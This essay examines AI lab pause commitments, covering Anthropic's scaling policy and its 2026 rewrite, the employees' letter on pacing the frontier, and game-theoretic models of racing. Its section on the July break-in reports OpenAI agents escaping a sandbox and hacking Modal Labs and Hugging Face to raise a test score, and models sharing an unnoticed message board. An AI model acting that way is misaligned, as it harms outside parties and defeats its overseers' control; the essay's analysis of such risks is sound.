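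## Anthropic's promise to pause alone, and its withdrawal

Anthropic did not join the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023. That September, as the proposed six months ran out, it promised to stop making its models stronger if it could no longer keep them safe, without waiting for anyone else to stop. It withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### What Anthropic promised

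Anthropic (2023) set out the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which meant early signs of dangerous abilities but no serious danger yet. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below.

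Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet these requirements. It defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power, so it could not avoid a pause by training more capable models on the same chips.

Staff would test a model at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. They would set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the danger point, so that a model could not pass it between tests. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had put them in place or shown that the test was too cautious. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

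Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the policy that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

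The promise was unusually specific about what would stop, what would trigger the pause and when work could resume. Its weak point was enforcement, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in the company's governance.

### The escape clause

The promise became conditional in October 2024, though few people noticed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that the second version of the policy replaced the narrow emergency exception with a much broader one. Anthropic kept the broader exception as a footnote in the May 2025 version. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own models would add little to the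 total risk. It would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. The main text still promised to pause training whenever security fell short.

METR had suggested a stricter clause of this kind in 2023, when it first proposed such policies. A company using that clause would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

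The other two leading labs soon added competitor clauses too. In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, saying they would do society little good unless every relevant developer applied them. It warned that its own adoption of these safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them.

OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's footnote had no condition as strict as the last one.

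OpenAI made a very different promise about rivals in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

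The two OpenAI texts do not strictly conflict, because one gives OpenAI a reason to stop racing when a careful rival is near the goal, and the other gives it a reason to relax its rules when the rival is careless. But OpenAI decides which kind of rival it faces, and it has a large interest in the answer, because recognising a rival as careful would mean giving up its own attempt. The Charter also does not cover a race in which several labs are close at once and each considers itself the careful one.

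All these competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, the extra danger one company adds to what is already there. This is reasonable to measure, but it can mislead when every company uses it, because five labs can each truthfully say that they add only a little when together they may add a lot. Anthropic had seen this problem in 2023, and explained in its footnote about other companies' models that it was leaving them out of the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

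### The rewrite of February 2026

Until then, the promise had never forced Anthropic to stop. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which it later said it had managed alone and at reasonable cost. That same month it narrowed the security standard, so it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the threats in question did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. That may be right, but the change also shows that a company that sets its own standard can meet it partly by changing it.

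The next thresholds were harder to assess. One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that crossing it was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On its own, it still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to keep a public list of safety goals,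 which it says are not "hard commitments". The policy also changes the threshold for automated research from the ability to do the work of one junior researcher to the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic expects. Since "highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, neither promise applies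 until AI can already speed up AI development dramatically.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower and better studies had not shown that the risk was high.
- Politics had moved against regulation, so governments were not going to impose the same safeguards on everyone.
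- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organisation, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a fourth in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he argues that the old policy gave the company the wrong incentives. Admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have meant pausing, perhaps for years, which put pressure on the people assessing the risk. Williams and Freund take the point seriously, writing that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

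This is a real defect, but Anthropic could have fixed it and kept the pause by giving the judgement to somebody else. The new policy provides for outside reviewers, though it did not require them for the models Anthropic had at the time. These reviewers comment on the company's reasoning but cannot stop a training run.

### Does a lone pause change anything?

Anthropic defended the rewrite by arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. It said "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

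Whether that is true depends first on who pauses. Suppose Anthropic has the best model and its nearest rival is six months behind. If Anthropic stops, the frontier stays where it is for six months, until the rival catches up. If the rival is two weeks behind, the delay is only two weeks. If Anthropic is second, its pause doesn't slow the frontier at all.

These figures hold only if the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader. In practice, followers train on the leader's outputs, copy its methods and learn from its products which ideas are worth trying. A rival that gets a third of its speed this way would need nine months instead of six to catch up with a leader that had stopped and released nothing new. A pause by the leader can therefore delay the frontier by more than the leader's lead, but only if its rivals depend on its work, since a rival with its own ideas and enough chips would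 barely slow down.

Anthropic accepts most of this by promising to delay while it has a significant lead. The argument against pausing alone is therefore best understood as an argument against pausing for longer than one's lead. It is strong against the open-ended pause Karnofsky feared, but weak against a three-month pause by a lab that is six months ahead.

How much one lab's pause helps depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can go to whichever lab has the weakest safeguards, so a pause by one careful company protects people very little. A pause helps more against the risk that a model escapes its own developer's control, because each lab running such a model adds a separate chance of disaster. If five labs each run an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.6%. If one lab stops and the others don't change what they do,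 that chance falls to about 7.8%. Rivals could cancel the gain by rushing to take the paused lab's customers, but they wouldn't necessarily do so. Anthropic itself lists sabotage by AI systems inside AI companies among the risks it must manage, so it can't treat all danger as coming from elsewhere.

Anthropic has believed since its early days that leading on safety requires building advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described in 2023. But a lab that stops training can still do safety research on the models it has. When Anthropic announced its original policy, it planned to use its strongest permitted models during a pause to develop the missing safeguards, and its customers would have kept their existing access. A pause of a few months would do little harm to the research. After two or three years, the company would be studying obsolete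 models with less money and fewer people, and its argument that safety research requires building advanced models would be much stronger.

A pause might also persuade others. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, because the company would have had to give something up. They think a report that admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic will probably spend a long time unable to show whether the risk is low or high, and that stopping during that time would look like crying wolf. He accepts that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" could one day be the best option, but he objects to promising it in advance.

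That worry is fair for a pause based on ambiguous test results, but it is weaker after an incident anyone can understand, such as a model breaking into another company's systems.

### Does the leader make the others run?

Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". To OpenAI, Anthropic is one of those competitors. If labs speed up because they see each other doing so, each helps create the pressure it cites as its reason for not slowing down.

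*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports the commentator Liron Shapira's argument that a company with Anthropic's reputation for caution makes building AI look acceptable for everyone. Rob Miles, who debated Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but agreed it would be better if nobody were moving toward superintelligence. In City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, former employee Jacob Coxon described the attitude inside the company: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

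Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, but its own account of its influence suggests that the effect is not zero. In 2023 it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other labs would copy its safeguards, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such policies. Rivals that watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety policy presumably watch its models too.

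Anthropic could answer that rivals might copy a published policy but not an actual pause, because publishing is much easier than stopping. That is plausible, but it makes the early success less impressive, since the other labs copied a promise that had not yet required any sacrifice. It also means that a withdrawal could spread. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. AI companies had already backed away from other pledges. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and then gradually reversed course.

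### Was it ever a promise?

Karnofsky says people misread the old policy. He points out that Anthropic could always revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He did not want the policy to prevent the company from changing course, but he concedes that it was easy to get that impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

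Anthropic had done much to create the expectation that it would pause alone. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the company's protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect. One commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company to the mast. Another says that people made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replies there that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Such recollections are hard to check, but the published texts show that in 2023 the only stated exception for a rival's conduct was an extreme emergency, and nobody claims that one occurred.

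A conditional promise can still be a promise when others know what to expect and can check whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's footnote of October 2024 attached a condition to its promise, but Anthropic would decide whether that condition had been met. Its power to rewrite the policy is a bigger problem. One of the commenters argues that a company has not committed itself to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time.

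The competitor clauses also allow a lab to lower its safeguards when rivals are close and stopping would be expensive, which is mainly when a promise to pause is useful. A lab with no serious rival has little reason to rush, so it hardly needs such a promise. The clauses could still help with a coordinated slowdown, since Anthropic promises to match its competitors if all of them are careful, but somebody would first have to produce strong evidence that they are.

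Karnofsky still credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from teams across the company. He thinks the fear of publicly missing its own standard was enough to achieve that. So the promise changed what Anthropic did when keeping it meant extra work rather than a halt.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but came to accept it because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. In the policy Karnofsky led, Anthropic blames "a collective action problem", but he writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and doubts that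 the other developers could be brought to behave similarly.

Anthropic has since moved slightly back toward its earlier promise. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In July it wrote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover. That wording does not commit Anthropic to pausing, though the company did later unilaterally delay a model's pretraining.

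### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 extinction statement Amodei had signed, published "MisAnthropic", a statement against his company. Anthropic was to start trading on the Nasdaq the next day, after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion and valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

The signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They say it warns of recursively self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first", has undercut its own safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas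 Wolf and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Some want AI to slow down and others want it to speed up. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent names on the day, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* put the total above 1,000 by 24 November.

The charge about broken pledges is the easiest to check, and it is correct about the pause. The charge of racing rests partly on what Anthropic told investors. Mint reports that the company's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. Amodei was meanwhile warning the public about the same loop. The lobbying charge is more disputed. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, while Anthropic cites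 the laws those states passed as evidence that its policy had a good influence.

The signers judge Anthropic against its own words and don't say whether any competitor is safer. A reader could accept every charge and still think Anthropic is the most careful frontier lab, which is roughly what the company has always claimed. Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment.

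## The 2026 employee letter and the problem of who slows first

On 4 June 2026, a little over three months after giving up its promise to pause alone, Anthropic said it would expect to pause alongside other labs. It made this offer in *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how much of its AI development the company had handed to Claude. Nearly eight weeks later, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools that such an offer depends on.

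### Anthropic's figures and its offer

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code rather than their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate of the productivity gain from Mythos Preview was fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

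Anthropic repeats one test with every new model, which allows a cleaner comparison. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Claude's judgement about what to try next is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. People at Anthropic still decide which problems are worth working on, and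 their reviews of Claude's code have become a bottleneck.

Anthropic concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It expects it would use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This conditional slowdown is better specified than "we would slow if others did". It would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on each other. Anthropic admits this is hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a lab that carried on in secret "could inherit the lead". It also says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but it doesn't propose answers.

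### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. The signers asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support them.

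On the first day *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The total was 1,171 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. By 13 September it was 1,386, the figure the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Most employees did not sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from the first evening, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. He found xAI conspicuously missing.

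The signers included many of the people who run the research. Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, signed, as did Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Kaplan and Clark of Anthropic. Amodei was the only head of a frontier lab among the names at the top of the list.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies after it was published. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In its endorsement, OpenAI said that pacing may be needed "at some point in the future", which is hardly more definite than the "at some point" in its February 2023 essay. By contrast, on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled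 with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

Nobody in charge of a leading lab had signed the 2023 call for a pause. Mowshowitz credits the wording for the difference. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the worst outcomes. This let people with very different views sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while his colleague Vie McCoy opposes stopping at all. The number of signatures therefore shows wide support for being able to slow down, but is weak evidence of how many signers would choose to do it.

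### Two labs and two games

The signers wrote that they went to the government because each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow alone. The Next Web quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right that nothing physically prevents a lab from stopping. A lab that says it can't slow alone means that it expects to lose by doing so, and whether it would lose depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is.

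Invented numbers make the point easier to see. Suppose two equal labs compete for a market worth 10. If they go at the same speed, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows, the racer gets 8 and the slow lab gets 2. Each racing lab also runs its own independent risk of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing, while a slow lab runs none. Multiplying what a lab would earn by the chance of avoiding disaster gives its expected payoff:

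| This lab | Its rival | Payoff if racing carries a 10% risk | Payoff if racing carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Slows | 7.2 | 4 |
| Slows | Races | 1.8 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 4.05 | 1.25 |

With a 10% risk, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7.2 instead of 5 if the rival slows, and 4.05 instead of 1.8 if the rival races. So both labs race and get 4.05 each, although both would have got 5 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' situation. Trust doesn't solve it, since a lab that was certain its rival would slow would still do better by racing. A penalty of more than 2.25 for racing would solve it, because slowing would then be the better choice whatever the rival does.

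With a 50% risk, a lab whose rival slows does better to slow too, because 5 beats 4. It races only if it expects its rival to race, and even then it gains very little. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but will each go after a hare if they doubt the others. Each lab needs assurance that the other will slow, rather than the threat of a fine, because neither wants to cheat. The lower the risk, the more assurance they need. At a 50% risk, a lab should slow if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that its rival will. At a 40% risk, it should slow only if that chance is better than three in four.

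The prizes are the same in both columns, so only the labs' belief about the danger determines which game they are in. With these prizes, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 37.5%, and above 60% a lab would slow down even if its rival raced. Different prizes would change those thresholds.

The source of the danger also matters. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses similar tables, mainly for rival states. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and restraint against a racer 0. It then cuts mutual racing from 2 to 1 to allow for catastrophe, but the dilemma remains because racing alone is still worth 4 instead of 3. Next it lowers the lone racer's payoff to 3, since being first may not bring decisive power over everyone else. That removes the gain from racing against a restrained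 rival, but racing still never does worse than restraint, so the table is not quite a stag hunt. Warnings that a race would end badly for everybody are therefore not enough to change what a lab should do. The lab has to believe that racing would be dangerous even if no one else raced.

A lab leader who sincerely believes that danger is high enough has a different problem from the one Axios described. He would not cheat on a joint slowdown, so he mainly needs a common starting date and a way to see what his rivals are doing. The verification tools the employees asked for would suit him well. A leader who privately thinks the risk is a few percent would need a law with penalties to hold him to a slowdown, however grave his public statements.

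One lab's sincerity is not enough, though. Suppose one lab believes the risk is 50% and its rival believes it is 10%. The rival will race anyway. The worried lab can work this out, so it races too, because 1.25 is better than 1. Zuckerberg's dissent therefore matters more than one missing signature. This may also explain an apparent tension in Anthropic's paper, where the company expects to slow down if others verifiably do, yet calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". Both can be true if Anthropic thinks its rivals are less worried than it is.

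### The 2013 race model

The payoff table allows only two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how much safety to give up. In its model, *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can get ahead by being more skilled or by taking fewer precautions.

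The winning team's AI works with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The expected gain and expected loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves their safety.

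Information makes things worse. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
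| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Both results have exceptions. Extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model has little bearing on a slowdown as such. Its teams choose their level of safety once, cannot react to what they see later, and cannot decide to wait. In the model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any lab had won the race. The teams also know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, but real labs disagree about this.

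### Who should go first

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that letting labs watch each other can help restrain them, despite the worry that such information is dangerous. In their model, two firms can change speed, or stop, at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. A firm that sees its rival speed up can respond by racing, and the prospect of that response helps deter both from speeding up. If firms can hide their newest models, one that cheats can build a lasting lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint then survives only if cheating is discovered quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help discover it sooner.

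Their results fall into regions much like those in the payoff example. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. So companies interested only in profit could pace themselves without government involvement, though nothing guarantees it.

In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows first. It holds back while the follower catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. The leader is willing to do this because it expects the follower to slow once they are level, but only if safety research is not too far behind. In one worked example, if the follower never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit instead of the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start, a loss of about 1.5%. The numbers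 are illustrative and the leader's lead is small, so the example can't be used to estimate what slowing would cost Anthropic or OpenAI. But it does show that a firm can lose little by slowing first, even if its rival never slows, when it can see what the rival is doing and speed up again.

A little evidence suggests that followers are harder to hold back than leaders. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponents' unsafe moves and took more risks when they were behind. The game was short, and these findings came from exploratory analysis rather than tests planned in advance. If labs behave similarly, a leader's request that everyone freeze in place would demand the most from the labs that are behind, which are also the most likely to refuse.

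Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. Gan models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

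The three labs would race into a 75% chance of catastrophe because each supplies only a third of the hazard, which on its own amounts to a chance of about 37%, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. Under a common rule, the industry would accept another month's delay in return for a 0.25% cut in the accumulated hazard. A racing lab would require an 8.3% cut, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest for the prize.

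Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. Gan's model is more informative about how the labs' speed changes with their number and with how much they publish. Two labs race more slowly than three, and three more slowly than four, which agrees with the 2013 model. If all labs published every finding immediately, they would slow to the joint pace, because none could get ahead. Real labs publish late and keep a good deal to themselves, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

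### Too weak a brake, or too useful a one

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thinks the employees asked for too little. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls the statement decent "by the standards of 2024". He argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge was likely to collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes. Soares wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control. Mowshowitz also prefers that wording but thinks "stop" would have cost many signatures. Mowshowitz is probably right, so the statement cannot show how many lab employees would support stopping.

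The signers also did not say what evidence would persuade them to use the tools. A lab can support preparation indefinitely without slowing down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Whether they do so is a fair test of their sincerity, because a lab could agree on what to measure and how to inspect it while losing very little of its lead.

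Other critics worry that the powers needed to slow AI development could be misused. Someone would have to know who is training what and be able to make them stop, and the same powers could keep new companies out or give governments control over a technology they already want to control. The Next Web reports the suspicion that established labs are trying to shut out new competitors. Mowshowitz dismisses those who fear "international tyranny". In O'Callahan (2026), *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, a Google engineer who signed the letter replies that everyone he knows on the list is sincere.

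He may well be right, but others can misuse what sincere people build. In the payoff table, mutual slowing divides the whole market between two existing labs. If slowing also saved them the cost of new chips, they would have a reason to agree to it even if there were no danger, which is why such agreements are suspect under antitrust law. Gan's common rule has the same weakness, since it maximises the labs' payoff and leaves out what customers lose by waiting.

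Critics who feared arbitrary government control had a recent example. In the two months before the statement, as Nolan describes, the Trump administration had restricted some frontier models and selectively released others with few rules and little transparency, and two Anthropic models had been unavailable for several weeks. This supports the critics' distrust, but it weakens their case against preparing, because the government could already hold back a model without any of the tools the employees wanted. Published rules on what triggers a slowdown, what ends it and who decides would limit that power. Anthropic had raised those questions in June, and the July signers did not answer them.

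## Pauses that labs actually took in 2026

While employees of AI companies were asking for ways to slow down together, Anthropic and OpenAI were already pausing some of their work independently. Between April and October 2026, each company withheld a model from general release, and OpenAI twice halted some of its training. The US government forced another pause in June. Almost everything known about the voluntary pauses comes from the companies themselves.

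### Mythos and the order of 12 June

On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, could exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. On 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most customers therefore waited nine weeks for a model of that strength.

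Amodei says Anthropic has given up some of its commercial lead at many points, but it is hard to say how much it gave up here. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Customers waited nine weeks, a little under a third of that lead, but a lead over the trend doesn't measure Anthropic's lead over any particular rival. Anthropic's staff also kept using the model during the wait, so the company gave up income but probably very little research.

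Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both this and a milder case, in which OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It is hard to call OpenAI's compliance either voluntary or compulsory, because the administration had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models.

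### The July break-in

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies. These were Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The damage seems to have been limited. IT Brew reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages.

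People were alarmed that the agents attacked strangers' computers in pursuit of an ordinary test score, and that the isolated environment, or sandbox, failed to contain them. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told IT Brew that such a test should be run on a system with no internet connection at all.

OpenAI discovered only after the break-in that its models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Because this went unnoticed for so long, the company can't be very confident about what else it has missed.

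### What OpenAI stopped in August

After the break-in, OpenAI restricted its research jobs, stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

OpenAI's statements about why it paused training don't quite agree. Around the end of July, Altman said the break-in had forced the pause. On 7 August, OpenAI instead reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. Eleven days later, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Path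 to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, places the two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident and says the company used it to secure its training systems.

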